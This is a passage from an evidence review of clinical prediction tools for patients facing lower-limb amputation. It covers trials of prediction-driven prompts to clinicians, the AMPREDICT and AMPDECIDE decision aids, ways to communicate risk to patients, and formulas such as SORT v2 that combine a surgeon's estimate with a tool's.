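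In the second study, the screen also recommended preventive treatment based on the patient's risk. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,483 patients treated before and after the change. Anaesthetists gave higher-risk patients an average of 0.5 more drugs each after the change, and this time the odds of nausea and vomiting fell. The odds ratio was 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83), which would lower a 40% risk to about 29%. Among high-risk patients, the odds ratio was 0.45 (0.28 to 0.72).

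The comparison is the best evidence here that a recommendation changes what clinicians do more than a number does, but the second study wasn't randomised. Also, 34 of its 42 attending anaesthetists had taken part in the first study and seen its results, so they may have decided to give more drugs even without the recommendation.

The recommendation made the number easier to use, but it also gave the anaesthetists a threshold, possibly a lower one than their own. Part of the benefit may have come from treating more people, in which case a notice telling anaesthetists to give everyone two drugs might have worked as well without a prediction. Neither study had a group that could test this. Kappen and colleagues conclude that to eliminate postoperative nausea, a hospital would have to use the drugs more liberally and set lower thresholds.

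### Predictions that prompt a conversation

*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that used predictions to get clinicians to talk with cancer patients about their prognosis, priorities and goals. The recommended action was a conversation, so acting on a wrong prediction would usually do little harm.

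The trial ran in nine cancer clinics in Pennsylvania, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. All the clinics began with usual care, and every four weeks the researchers introduced the intervention at another randomly chosen group of clinics (a stepped-wedge design). Each Thursday, clinicians received an email showing how their number of conversations compared with their colleagues'. The email linked to a list of up to six of the following week's patients, those with the highest predicted risk of dying within 180 days. The list left out patients whose risk was below 10%. On the morning of each listed patient's appointment, clinicians who had not opted out received a text message reminder.

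Clinicians hardly had to interpret the prediction. Manz and colleagues say the list showed the patients' names, any earlier conversations and a box for turning off the reminder, but they don't mention a percentage risk. The algorithm chose the patients, and the clinicians saw them described as people who might benefit from a conversation.

Clinicians documented a conversation at 15.2% of high-risk patients' visits, up from 3.6%, an adjusted increase of 11.6 percentage points. Conversations with patients who were not on the lists also became more common, by nearly two percentage points.

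Manz and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the emails, lists and texts. For about a year, however, clinicians had already been receiving weekly emails that compared them with their colleagues, and these continued during the control period. The rate in that period was still only 3.6%, so the lists and texts probably accounted for most of the effect, although the wording of the emails changed too.

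The measured outcome was a note on a particular template. Clinicians do not seem to have merely switched to that template, because they wrote other kinds of care-planning notes at about 2% of high-risk visits both before and after the change, and a switch would have lowered that share. They may still have begun to write down conversations that they used to leave unrecorded.

Manz, Zhang and colleagues followed 20,506 patients for 40 weeks and found that the increase in serious illness conversations lasted (*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, 2023). These conversations took place at 13.5% of high-risk visits with the nudges, compared with 3.4% under usual care, so most high-risk visits still did not include one.

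The effect on patients is much less certain. Among those who died, 7.5% (72 of 957) in the intervention period had chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 10.4% (24 of 231) in the control period. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.57), which suggests a very large effect, but the raw figures give an odds ratio of only 0.70 (about 0.43 to 1.14). Adjustment is necessary in a stepped-wedge trial because the intervention patients are treated later. But the result depends heavily on that adjustment and on the 24 control patients who had these drugs, so it needs repeating.

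In-hospital deaths, intensive care admissions and hospice use did not change significantly. The researchers didn't measure mood or quality of life, though improving them is among the main reasons for having these conversations.

A later trial found a smaller effect. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (2024) randomised clusters of clinicians caring for 4,450 high-risk patients, and tested prompts to clinicians, to patients, and to both. Prompting both was associated with what the researchers call a marginal improvement in documented conversations (ratio of hazard ratios 1.55 against an active control). Prompts probably help, but a hospital that introduces them may not see the fourfold increase found in the first trial.

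### Working with a tool every day

After the first nausea study, Kappen and colleagues interviewed eight of the 57 anaesthetists and surveyed 53. Anaesthetists who had seen the predictions said they used them but couldn't explain how. One had used the numbers for a while to decide on treatment, then gradually stopped without knowing why. Another sometimes remembered only at the end of an operation that the risk had been high.

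Workload is one reason. The anaesthetists normally decided about these drugs by intuition, while dealing with many problems more dangerous than nausea. To use a predicted percentage, they had to stop and weigh it against each drug's side effects for that patient. They also thought of nausea as a side effect of anaesthesia rather than a major complication, so preventing it was easy to skip when they were busy.

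Anaesthetists in the usual-care group, who hadn't seen the predictions, expected that a displayed risk would mainly remind them to think about nausea. A reminder can be useful, but a message without a prediction could also provide one.

The survey also suggests that attitudes reveal little about behaviour. Anaesthetists who had seen the predictions had more favourable attitudes towards preventing nausea than those who had not. But within the trial, those with more favourable attitudes did not give more preventive drugs (rate ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.01). If a hospital surveyed its staff after introducing a tool, they could be enthusiastic even if care had not changed.

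Feedback on patients' outcomes had mixed effects. After a year, the anaesthetists who saw predictions received figures on their own patients. One was shocked by how many had been sick, because patients often become nauseous on the ward after the anaesthetist has left. Another had become more aware of the problem and given more drugs, then learned that this "did not change a thing". Surgeons who rarely see amputees after the wound has healed might be just as surprised by such figures, but feedback can also persuade clinicians that a tool isn't worth the effort.

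Someone also has to supply the tool's data. The hospital in Utrecht recorded operations as free text, which the software couldn't use, so the researchers had it infer the type of operation from the surgical department. About a quarter of patients had no recorded history of nausea or travel sickness, so the software estimated that too. The anaesthetist couldn't ask the patients because they were already under anaesthetic. The software could therefore show a prediction for every patient, but some predictions were based partly on guesses about facts that a colleague in the preoperative clinic might have known.

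Clinicians in other specialties describe similar obstacles. *Facilitators and Barriers of the Use of Prognostic Models*, a 2025 systematic review of acute neurological care, found that clinicians worried about losing autonomy, being held accountable, disrupting their workflow and coming into conflict with other professions. They also valued the models for reassurance about their own judgement and for talking with families. In a survey reported in *Predicting outcomes in chronic kidney disease*, half of the kidney specialists agreed that prediction models can give patients false expectations, and 38% agreed that they take too long to use. There are more than a dozen prediction rules for amputation, and *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a 2019 review, notes that clinicians may not know a rule exists, particularly when researchers have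 published several for the same condition.

Most of this evidence comes from what clinicians say. The barriers they describe may be their real reasons for ignoring a tool, or they may be explanations that sound better than habit. The anaesthetist who stopped using the numbers couldn't tell which it was.

### Liability and colleagues

One of the Utrecht anaesthetists liked the idea of a recommendation but added, "I am in charge and I am also responsible." Feeling responsible could make clinicians either less or more willing to use a tool.

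Xiao shows the first possibility in a mathematical model of online consultations. A physician can either confirm an AI's diagnosis quickly or make an independent one, which takes more effort but is more accurate. If the diagnosis is wrong, the physician bears a share of the loss. Working independently is worthwhile once that share exceeds

$$\text{threshold share} = \frac{\text{extra effort}}{\text{loss} \times \text{gain in accuracy}}$$

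In Xiao's example, diagnosing independently takes extra effort valued at 60 and raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, and an error causes a loss of 2,000. Independent diagnosis therefore reduces the expected loss by 2,000 × 0.05, or 100. Physicians who bear less than 60% of the loss (60/100) will confirm the AI's answer, and those who bear more will do the work themselves. If the loss from an error doubles, this threshold falls to 30%.

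These numbers are assumptions, and the conclusion depends on the physician being more accurate than the AI. For predictions of death within a year of an amputation, the best tool is probably at least as accurate as the surgeon. If it is more accurate, the same reasoning gives the surgeon no reason to depart from it, regardless of liability. Real liability may also depend on how a decision looks afterwards. If a surgeon operates on a patient with a recorded 80% risk of death and the patient dies, others can question the surgeon about that recorded risk. That could lead surgeons to avoid difficult operations or to avoid using the calculator.

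Colleagues can strengthen or weaken a tool's influence. To strengthen it, Manz and colleagues showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. In Utrecht, the researchers encouraged the anaesthetists who saw the predictions to discuss them with each other, but one anaesthetist said that nausea still rarely came up when staff discussed cases. The professions involved in an amputation may also use different tools. If the physiotherapist's tool predicts that a patient won't walk and the surgeon has already promised a prosthesis, they may argue about whose opinion counts before the prediction affects the patient's care.

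### What could carry over to amputation

SUPPORT's patients were the most similar to people facing amputation, since they were in hospital, very ill and likely to die soon. The trial's result suggests that adding a predicted risk of death to the record, without changing anything else, would achieve little. The trial is old, and surgeons may respond differently from the physicians in it, but the vignette experiments with surgeons suggest the same conclusion.

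The benefit of adding a recommendation to a prediction applies only partly to amputation. Preventive drugs for nausea are cheap and their side effects are mostly minor, so a hospital can reasonably set one threshold for nearly everyone. But it has no sound basis for recommending amputation above or below a set percentage, because two patients with the same predicted survival may feel very differently about living without a leg.

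Recommendations make more sense for smaller actions around the operation, such as asking a palliative care doctor to visit, having a physiotherapist assess the patient beforehand, or finding out who could help at home. An unnecessary visit does little harm, so the risk threshold for recommending one is low, perhaps so low that the tool adds nothing. Manz and colleagues flagged patients with at least a 10% risk of death within 180 days. Average mortality after an amputation is already close to 10% at 30 days, so the average patient would almost certainly be flagged. A vascular ward would do better to have the conversation with every patient than to wait for an algorithm to flag them.

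The cancer clinicians also received their lists days before a scheduled appointment, whereas a patient with a rapidly spreading infection may need an amputation the same day. Reminders would suit vascular clinics, where patients with worsening circulation return repeatedly and the surgeon can still choose between treatments.

Surgeons would also have much less practice with a tool than the anaesthetists had. An anaesthetist in Utrecht who saw the predictions typically treated 162 patients during the first study. PERCEIVE's 38 hospitals enrolled an average of 14 amputation patients each in about eight months, and those patients would have been split among several surgeons in each hospital. A surgeon who sees a prediction a few times a year is unlikely to remember which outcome it covers or which predictors it uses, so the screen would have to show both every time.

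## How can a prediction enter the conversation with a patient facing amputation?

The trials described so far mostly tested whether a prediction changes what clinicians do. Clinicians can also share the prediction with the patient, who may choose differently after hearing it. Developers in the American veterans' health service have built two web tools for this, the AMPREDICT Decision Support Tool for clinicians and the AMPDECIDE decision aids for patients.

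### What the AMPREDICT tool calculates

The tool predicts death, re-amputation and independent mobility at one year for three amputation levels: across the foot (transmetatarsal), below the knee and above the knee. It uses a separate model for each outcome, and the one for death is AMPREDICT-Mortality, which did well in PERCEIVE. Czerniecki, Thompson and colleagues developed the re-amputation model in *Predicting reamputation risk in patients undergoing lower extremity amputation* (2019), using the records of 5,260 veterans, of whom 24.4% had another amputation on the same leg within a year. The model has a C-statistic of 0.72, and its 11 predictors are amputation level, sex, smoking, alcohol, pain at rest, anticoagulant drugs, diabetes, chronic lung disease, white cell count, kidney failure and previous revascularisation. On average, the predicted risk was 11.2 percentage points higher for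 patients who needed another amputation than for those who didn't, so many patients who needed one must have had an unremarkable prediction.

Medical Algorithms' *AMPREDICT model of Czerniecki et al for predicting mobility* lists the mobility model's two definitions of independence. Basic mobility means getting out of a chair, walking indoors and on even ground outside, climbing stairs with a handrail, and managing a kerb, with or without a walking aid. Advanced mobility includes walking on uneven ground, getting up from the floor and carrying something while walking. A patient who hears "independent" may imagine carrying the shopping home, which basic mobility does not include.

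The three figures also describe different groups. The mortality model covers everyone who had an amputation, while the other two cover only people who survived the year. Suppose the tool gives a 25% risk of death and a 20% risk of re-amputation (invented figures). Of 100 such patients, 75 survive, and 15 of those (20% of 75) have another amputation. That leaves 60 alive without one, whereas subtracting both percentages from 100 would give 55. The re-amputation figure leaves out people who had a second amputation and then died within the year, so it isn't quite the right figure for a patient who asks, "Will I need another operation?"

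### Testing and use

*The Development and Usability of the AMPREDICT Decision Support Tool* describes how the developers built the web page with an expert panel and tested it with ten clinicians from different specialties. Each clinician thought aloud while trying the tool on a hypothetical patient and on one from their own practice, according to Vascular News' *Physicians call for clinical application of “helpful, meaningful” AMPREDICT decision support tool*. They were then interviewed and completed a usability questionnaire scored from 1 (best) to 7. The average score was 1.57 and the worst was 3.21. The clinicians expected to use the tool to advise patients about amputation level, set expectations, and teach.

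A good usability score means clinicians found the page easy to use, but they could still have misread its output, and the test included no patients. A version that overstated every risk by 30 points would probably have scored just as well. The developers advise caution when using the tool outside the veterans' service, and they excluded patients with severe conditions such as widespread cancer or paraplegia.

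The tool has since spread. University of Washington's *Translating research into care*, which dates from after June 2025, claims that AMPREDICT and AMPDECIDE together have more than 6,000 users in 79 countries, but doesn't explain how they were counted. In a voluntary survey of 34 clinicians in the veterans' service, nearly 80% said they used the tools regularly, but clinicians who like a tool are more likely to answer a survey about it. The university gives no results on whether the tools change decisions or help patients. VA Puget Sound Healthcare System's *The VHA AMPREDICT Decision Support Tool* (2022) described a funded project to bring AMPREDICT to the point of care. Three years later, the team was still working to add it to the service's electronic record.

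The AMPDECIDE aids give patients average risks for each amputation level, along with videos of patients and clinicians. One aid is for choosing between amputation at the foot and below the knee, and the other is for choosing between below and above the knee. Czerniecki, Matlock and colleagues (2024), in *Development of the AMPDECIDE Decision Aid to Facilitate Shared Decision Making*, identified five things that matter to patients choosing between the foot and below the knee: walking, healing, the intensity of rehabilitation, how easy a prosthesis is to use, and the length of the remaining limb. They found adequate evidence comparing these two levels only for walking and healing.

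Researchers have barely begun to test the aids. *AMPDECIDE amputation level patient decision aids*, a 2025 feasibility study, aimed for up to 36 patients and enrolled 11, nine of whom had already had their amputation. The 17% improvement in knowledge reported in the abstract was a gain of two points on a 12-point test among five people, measured straight after they used the aid. Staff often identified patients too close to the operation to recruit them. Recruitment was better at the hospital that required a clinician to introduce the study, where eight of nine patients joined, compared with three of nine at the other. The researchers were still planning a larger trial of whether the aids work.

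### One consultation

A hypothetical patient illustrates what a prediction can add to this conversation. He is 68, has gangrene in one foot, and was walking until last month. His surgeon thinks a below-knee amputation would probably heal and an above-knee amputation almost certainly would.

The figures below are published averages, which the tool would replace with estimates for him. The re-amputation rates are from the AMPREDICT cohort. The walking rates are from *Predictors of Ambulatory Status at 1 Year Following Major Lower Extremity Amputation*, which covers 2,055 patients who could walk before the operation.

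| Within or at one year | Below the knee | Above the knee |
|---|---|---|
| Another amputation on the same leg | 26 in 100 | 10 in 100 |
| Walking | 67 in 100 | 50 in 100 |

If these differences applied to him, then for every 100 men like him who chose the below-knee operation, 17 more would walk and 16 more would have another amputation. Let W be how much walking is worth to him and R how bad another amputation would be. The below-knee operation is the better choice when 0.17W is greater than 0.16R, so walking has to matter to him at least about as much as avoiding another amputation.

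Surgeons tend to amputate below the knee in fitter patients with better circulation, so the table probably overstates how much the lower operation would improve his chance of walking, and it may understate the extra risk of re-amputation. If the lower operation raised his chance of walking by 10 points and his risk of re-amputation by 20, then to justify choosing it, walking would have to matter twice as much to him as avoiding another amputation.

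Mortality is even harder to compare in this way. In *Mortality after major lower extremity amputation and association with index level*, a study of Danish databases, 20% of patients died within a year of a below-knee amputation and 46% within a year of an above-knee one (2021 figures). The difference remained after adjustment, but if the surgeon presented it as caused by the higher operation, the patient might choose a below-knee amputation that won't heal, believing it will save his life.

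Only the patient can supply W and R. The veterans interviewed for *Understanding the experience of veterans who require lower limb amputation* differed widely on this. One wanted to walk without even a cane so that nobody would think him handicapped, while another said he wasn't ashamed of his wheelchair. For several, losing the ability to drive was among the worst parts. *‘Leaving the Door Open’*, by Ong, Murray and colleagues, found that work also matters in non-emergency amputations for people with diabetic foot ulcers. The patient also knows whether there are stairs at home and who could help during a second recovery.

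*Comparing patient and provider priorities around amputation level outcomes* (Poehler, Czerniecki and colleagues, 2023) uses a formal method, multiple criteria decision analysis, to compare what patients and clinicians weigh when choosing an amputation level. A surgeon can learn much of the same by asking the patient, "If you had to have a second operation to have a better chance of walking, would it be worth it?"

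The surgeon should also tell the patient how reliable the tool is, particularly outside the American veterans' service. This patient's choice of amputation level depends mainly on the predictions of mobility and re-amputation, and the models for these did much worse in PERCEIVE than the mortality model.

### What patients and clinicians say about these conversations

Most of the 12 veterans described a passive role. They believed that gangrene left no choice, or they trusted the doctor. One said, "I just took his word for it and he did it." A few had their amputations under sedation with little or no discussion beforehand. None could describe a conversation comparing amputation across the foot with amputation below the knee, although each had undergone one of the two. The researchers judged that nine of the 12 had come through an emergency department, which may explain some of this.

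But patients could influence the decision when they spoke up. One begged the surgeons not to amputate above the knee. They did more tests, found an artery that might supply the shin, and agreed to amputate below the knee. Another patient, a former Marine, treated his doctors like officers, so he brought an advocate to ask the questions he wouldn't. A patient like him may never ask for a prediction, even if he wants one.

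Henderson, Turner and colleagues (2023) interviewed 22 patients and 21 surgeons and rehabilitation physicians for *Mortality Conversations Between Male Veterans and Their Providers*. Both groups said that conversations about death were uncommon before an amputation, so patients seldom hear a prediction about mortality, the outcome AMPREDICT predicts best. Most clinicians saw value in these conversations, though some were worried about having them.

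Surgeons in Denmark described their conversations more favourably than the veterans did. *Shared decision-making when deciding on lower extremity amputation level* (Støvring, Simony and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 27 vascular surgeons and 24 orthopaedic surgeons, who make the final decision there. 96% of the orthopaedic surgeons and 70% of the vascular surgeons said they explained the advantages and disadvantages of different levels. The accounts may differ because the veterans' came from another country, because patients forget what they were told, or because surgeons overestimate how much they explain.

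The Danish surgeons identified several barriers:

- 63% of the orthopaedic surgeons and 45% of the vascular surgeons seldom or never saw a genuine choice of level, because of poor circulation, doubtful healing or the patient's limited function.
- About two in five thought that patients struggled to understand the options, and about a third thought patients were too emotional to discuss them.
- Some vascular surgeons said little about amputation because the decision belonged to an orthopaedic colleague, while orthopaedic surgeons sometimes met the patient too late for a real discussion.

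Only 55% said they would use a decision tool, and most did not know that any existed. A tool could not create a choice where circulation allows amputation at only one level, but some surgeons said it would be useful earlier, while the patient still had options.

Støvring and colleagues also cite *Perceived shared decision-making among patients undergoing lower-limb amputation and their care teams* (Leonard, Sayre and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that clinicians try to consider patients' preferences, but that patients' poor health and distress make this difficult. They warn that surgeons may involve a patient less if they doubt that the patient can take in the information. Surgeons can also misjudge what patients want. Among the orthopaedic surgeons, 54% thought patients preferred the surgeon to make the final decision after hearing their opinion. Only two of the 11 Americans in the AMPDECIDE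 study wanted the amputation level to be decided this way, though people who volunteer to test a decision aid probably want more say than most.

Another reason to start early, rather than on the morning of the operation, is to give the patient time to adjust to the predicted probability. In *Patient quality of life determinants in decision-making regarding amputation*, a qualitative study of people with arterial disease, Lightstone, Eisenberg and colleagues (2026) conclude that surgeons should raise the possibility of amputation early and help patients prepare emotionally, because adjustment begins well before surgery.

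### Putting the number into words

AMPDECIDE displays risks as rows of small human figures. For amputation across the foot, 40 out of 100 figures are marked as having further surgery within a year, compared with 26 out of 100 for amputation below the knee. Showing the risk as a frequency makes it clear that the number describes a group of patients, and using 100 people for both levels makes the risks easy to compare.

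The same two numbers can sound quite different depending on the wording. A surgeon who favours the below-knee operation could truthfully say that amputating across the foot raises the risk of further surgery by more than half. A surgeon who favours amputating across the foot could also truthfully say that most people, 60 in 100, need no further surgery afterwards. Fairer wording would give the frequency for each operation and say both how many people need another operation and how many do not. For amputation across the foot, the patient would hear that 40 in 100 need another operation and 60 do not.

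There is little evidence on which display works best for amputation patients. Everyone asked in the feasibility study found the aid easy to use, but they generally had good literacy and confidence with numbers, and the study didn't compare displays. Two patients thought one of the videos favoured a particular amputation level, and the team re-recorded it. A video of an enthusiastic patient can make an aid favour one option even when its numbers are balanced.

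Patients can misunderstand the time frame of a prediction as easily as its wording. On the averages given earlier, about nine in 100 patients die within 30 days of an amputation and 29 in 100 within a year. A surgeon who says "nine in ten people get through this" is right about the first month, but the patient may think the figure covers the whole year.

Patients also need to hear that nobody can tell which 26 of the 100 will need another operation, and that the 26% may be wrong for their hospital. A surgeon could say, "About a quarter of people like you need another operation. That figure comes from American veterans, so it could be higher or lower here." This wording is more honest than "26%" and probably easier to remember.

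Clinicians can soften a number so much that the patient learns very little from it. "A good chance of walking" could mean 50% or 90%, and the patient will probably choose the more hopeful meaning. One veteran recalled only being told that everything would be OK. Vagueness can be kind, and can be accurate when the prediction is poor, but the patient can't tell whether the surgeon is vague because the evidence is weak or because the news is bad.

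### Patients who do not want the number

Some of the patients Henderson and colleagues interviewed thought conversations about mortality were unnecessary. A patient has a right not to know, and hearing a predicted risk of death may only frighten someone who has already decided on surgery and would not change their mind. The estimate may also be wrong, and it is hard to forget.

But clinicians are poor judges of which patients want to know their risk. Many of the patients in Henderson and colleagues' study were open to the conversation. So were all six patients who answered the question in the AMPDECIDE study, though two of them were unsure whether personal risks belonged in a decision aid. Most people in that study had already survived their amputation, however, and it is easier to want to know the risk of death once it has passed. Patients also can't make an informed decision to avoid the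 subject if they have never heard that the risk is high.

Henderson and colleagues suggest that clinicians raise the topic, explain why it may be worth discussing, and let the patient decline. This seems right, because an offer burdens the patient much less than an unwanted number. The surgeon can say, "Some people want to know how long they are likely to live after this operation, because it affects what they choose. Would you?" The patient may want to know the chance of walking but not the risk of death, or may want a daughter to hear both. LER Magazine's *New Resources Use Shared Decision-Making Approach to Help Inform Difficult Decisions*, which describes a similar aid for partial foot amputation, notes that some people need time to reflect, so a patient who declines at first may want the prediction a few days later.

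The hardest case is a patient who doesn't want to hear her predicted risk when the decision depends on it. If a very frail woman is likely to die within months whether or not she has the amputation, she may prefer palliative care, but she can't consider it seriously if she expects to live for years. The surgeon doesn't need to give her a percentage, but should make sure she knows that she may not live long, and ask how she would want to spend the time.

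## When do a clinician and a tool together predict better than either alone?

Complementarity means that a surgeon and a tool together predict better than either does alone. This can happen only if the surgeon knows something relevant that the tool's predictors don't capture, and if the person or formula combining the two estimates uses that knowledge without adding more error than information.

Surgeons very often have information that the tool doesn't use. Wong and colleagues suggest that clinicians take account of frailty, the severity of a patient's illnesses, motivation, social circumstances and how difficult the operation is likely to be. AMPREDICT-Mortality has an entry for heart failure, but not for whether a patient has to stop for breath when crossing a room. Using such knowledge well is harder than having it. A surgeon may be right that a patient is frailer than the tool's predictors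 suggest, and still raise the estimated risk of death so far that the tool's estimate would have been closer.

Either a formula or the clinician can combine the clinician's estimate with the tool's. With a formula, the clinician states an estimate and a computer merges it with the tool's, using weights fitted to past patients. Without one, the clinician looks at the tool's figure, weighs it mentally, and settles on a number. People describe both methods as clinician and tool working together, but the results have been quite different.

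### Combining 20% and 50%

The surgeon of the man with gangrene estimated his risk of death within a year at 50%, and the tool estimated 20%. In the one-year results of Gwilym and colleagues, a clinician's estimate of 50% corresponded to an observed risk of about 37%. So the estimates to combine are the tool's 20% and the surgeon's adjusted 37%, and the average risk in the patient's group is 28.4%.

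It is easiest to work in odds. The average odds of death are 0.397. The tool's odds are 0.25, or 0.63 times the average, and the surgeon's corrected odds are 0.587, or 1.48 times the average. Suppose the two are independent given the outcome. This means that among patients who died, a high prediction from the tool didn't make a high prediction from the surgeon any more likely, and the same was true among survivors. Bayes' theorem then allows the two multipliers to be applied one after the other: 0.397 × 0.63 × 1.48 = 0.37, which is a probability of 27%. In log-odds the rule is

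$$\text{combined} = \text{tool} + \text{clinician} - \text{average} = -1.386 - 0.533 + 0.925 = -0.994$$

The average has to come off once because both estimates already include it.

Now suppose the surgeon based her estimate only on the man's age and heart failure, which the tool already uses. She then disagrees with the tool only because she reads the same facts less accurately, so the answer stays at 20%. Real surgeons and tools fall between these extremes, since both respond to age and dialysis but only the surgeon sees the patient. Researchers can't tell from the two numbers alone how much the surgeon's and the tool's information overlaps, so they have to estimate it from many patients for whom they have both predictions.

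Overlap in the information they use matters even when the surgeon and the tool agree. If both estimates are 40% after correction and rest on independent information, the combined risk is 53%, because each estimate adds separate evidence that the patient's risk is above average. If both rest on the same information, the combined risk is 40%. Averaging the two estimates would give 40% in both cases.

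To score the predictions for the man with gangrene, suppose his true risk is 27%, in the sense that 27 in 100 patients with the same two predictions die. The expected Brier score of a prediction q, when the true risk is p, is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Nobody can reduce the first part, which is 0.197 here. The second part is the penalty for being wrong about the risk.

| Prediction | Where it comes from | Expected Brier score |
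|---|---|---|
| 50% | The surgeon alone | 0.250 |
| 35% | The surgeon, after moving halfway to the tool | 0.2035 |
| 20% | The tool alone | 0.202 |
| 27% | The formula | 0.197 |

The surgeon who moves halfway to the tool's estimate, roughly the average in the vignette experiment, improves greatly on her first estimate. But the tool alone would still have done slightly better, so this is not complementarity. To beat the tool, she would need a final estimate between 20% and 34%, which requires a weight of advice (the share of the distance she moves) above 0.53.

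It is fair to compare the clinician with the tool alone, even though no hospital would let a calculator decide on an amputation. The prediction is only one part of the decision, and she could have used the tool's 20% unchanged.

Most of the surgeon's error comes from using her uncorrected estimate of 50%. The midpoint between the tool's 20% and her corrected estimate of 37% is 28.5%, which scores almost as well as the formula. For this patient, a surgeon who knew how pessimistic her high estimates tend to be could get most of the formula's benefit without calculating log-odds.

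Whether the surgeon's 35% is more accurate than either estimate alone also depends on the tool's calibration. In PERCEIVE, patients with an AMPREDICT-Mortality prediction of 20% had an observed risk of about 25%. With 25% in place of 20%, the formula gives 33%. If that is the true risk, her 35% is closer to it than her own 50% or the tool's 20%. Whether moving halfway toward the tool's prediction succeeds can therefore depend on an error in the tool that she cannot see at the bedside.

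### A formula that includes the clinician: SORT version 2

The largest test of a formula is Wong and colleagues' SNAP-2: EPICCS study, which covered 22,631 patients having inpatient surgery during one week in 2017. Before each operation, the team chose one of six ranges for the risk of death within 30 days, from under 1% to over 50%. The researchers also calculated the risk with SORT. *The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool* (Protopapa, Simpson and Moonesinghe, 2025) lists SORT's six inputs as age, cancer, the urgency, severity and type of the operation, and the ASA grade. The ASA grade is a clinician's rating of the patient's general health, so even the original tool included some judgement.

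The researchers then took the 17,845 patients whose teams had relied on judgement alone and fitted a formula to both estimates. The result is SORT version 2:

$$\log\frac{R}{1-R} = -6.403 + 0.0403 \times \text{SORT's risk in \%} + c$$

R is the combined risk, and c depends on the team's estimate. The value of c is 0 for an estimate under 1%, 1.487 for 1–2.5%, 2.365 for 2.6–5%, 3.074 for 5.1–10%, 4.156 for 10.1–50% and 5.028 for over 50%. The table applies the formula to a few combinations.

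| Team's estimate | Combined risk if SORT gives 2% | Combined risk if SORT gives 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 5.1–10% | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| 10.1–50% | 10% | 19% |
| Over 50% | 22% | 36% |

The formula combines the two estimates and also corrects for the teams' pessimism. For example, when a team puts the risk above 50% and SORT gives 20%, the combined estimate is only 36%.

The team's estimate also affects the combined prediction far more than SORT's does. Raising SORT's figure from 2% to 20% about doubles the combined odds of death, while moving the team's estimate from the lowest range to 10.1–50% multiplies them by 64. This gap doesn't show that the teams' estimates were that much more informative, because the formula uses SORT's risk as a plain percentage. A rise from 0.2% to 2% therefore adds less than 8% to the odds, even though the predicted risk is ten times higher.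 Half the patients had a SORT risk of 0.4% or less, so SORT's figure hardly changes their combined prediction. Entering the risk as log-odds would probably have given SORT more influence.

Even so, the combination had a C-statistic of 0.920, compared with 0.886 for the teams alone and 0.900 for SORT alone. Both improvements were statistically significant in tests that compared predictions for the same patients (P < 0.001 and P = 0.021). This is complementarity, at least in ranking patients, although the gain over SORT is small.

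Most of the improvement over judgement alone came from correctly lowering the risk estimates for patients whom the teams had rated too high. This could change their care. Protopapa and colleagues explain that patients with a risk above 5% might benefit from critical care, and those with a risk of 1% or more from a lower level of extra monitoring. If the team estimates a patient's risk at 5.1–10% and SORT gives 2%, the combined risk is 3.7%, which is below the threshold for critical care. However, a team that still wants a critical care bed for the patient can raise the combined risk to 10% by choosing the next range up.

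NCEPOD's download page for the tool, *The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT)*, recommends that senior decision-makers supply the estimate. PERCEIVE gives this some support, since its consultant surgeons ranked patients' 30-day risk better than its trainees did. The clinician should also commit to the estimate before seeing SORT's figure. Otherwise the estimate will partly reflect that figure, and the formula will count it twice.

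Wong and colleagues developed and tested the formula on the same patients, only 188 of whom died. They corrected for overfitting by repeating the analysis on 1,000 resamples of the data, but this can't show how the formula would perform in other hospitals. Calibration was good in every surgical specialty except vascular surgery, which performs most of these amputations.

PERCEIVE then tested SORT version 2 on amputation patients. *Short term risk prediction after major lower limb amputation* reports that it was the best method of predicting death within 30 days, with a Brier score of 0.082 and better calibration than the clinicians. If the 52 early deaths were among all 537 patients, giving everyone the average risk would have scored about 0.087, so the best method was only modestly better than making no individual predictions. It is also uncertain how much of the success came from including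 the clinicians' estimates, because SORT version 2 differs from the other tools in many ways. Isolating their contribution requires comparing SORT with and without them on the same amputation patients.

A study of pancreatic cancer surgery, *Validation of the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) and SORT v2*, describes itself as the first external validation of version 2, though PERCEIVE's results had come out the year before. Both versions ranked patients by risk very well but underestimated mortality in nearly every subgroup. In a few subgroups the ranking was perfect, which usually means there were very few deaths. The underestimation is more informative, and Protopapa and colleagues, who all helped develop the original SORT, now call for recalibration.

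Yang and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of surgeons' predictions and reached a similar conclusion, that tools which include the surgeon's judgement performed best. However, PERCEIVE was one of those studies, so the review is not fully independent evidence, and the studies were too different to pool.

PERCEIVE's one-year results do not include a combined tool. The 27% in the worked example is therefore what a formula might give, and nobody has yet shown in that cohort that such a formula would predict better than AMPREDICT-Mortality.

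### Combining the estimates mentally

To reach 27% without a formula, the surgeon would need to know how pessimistic she usually is, whether the tool is calibrated for her hospital, what the average risk is, and how much of her information the tool already uses. Few surgeons can know all of this.

SNAP-2 allows a rough comparison with the formula. In 4,751 cases, teams estimated risk using both a risk tool and their own judgement. Their estimates had a C-statistic of 0.88, no better than the 0.89 of teams who used judgement alone, and overestimated risk in much the same way. The formula reached 0.92. The comparison is unfair because teams chose when to consult a tool, and the patients they chose were more than twice as likely to die. Predictions are harder to get right among patients who are all fairly ill. Still, these results give no sign that seeing a tool's output improved the teams'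 estimates as the formula did.

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than 100 experiments in many fields. People with AI often did better than people alone, but on average they did not do better than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the task was to create something, such as text or images, but it did significantly worse than the better one alone when the task was to make predictions. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence did not reliably help.

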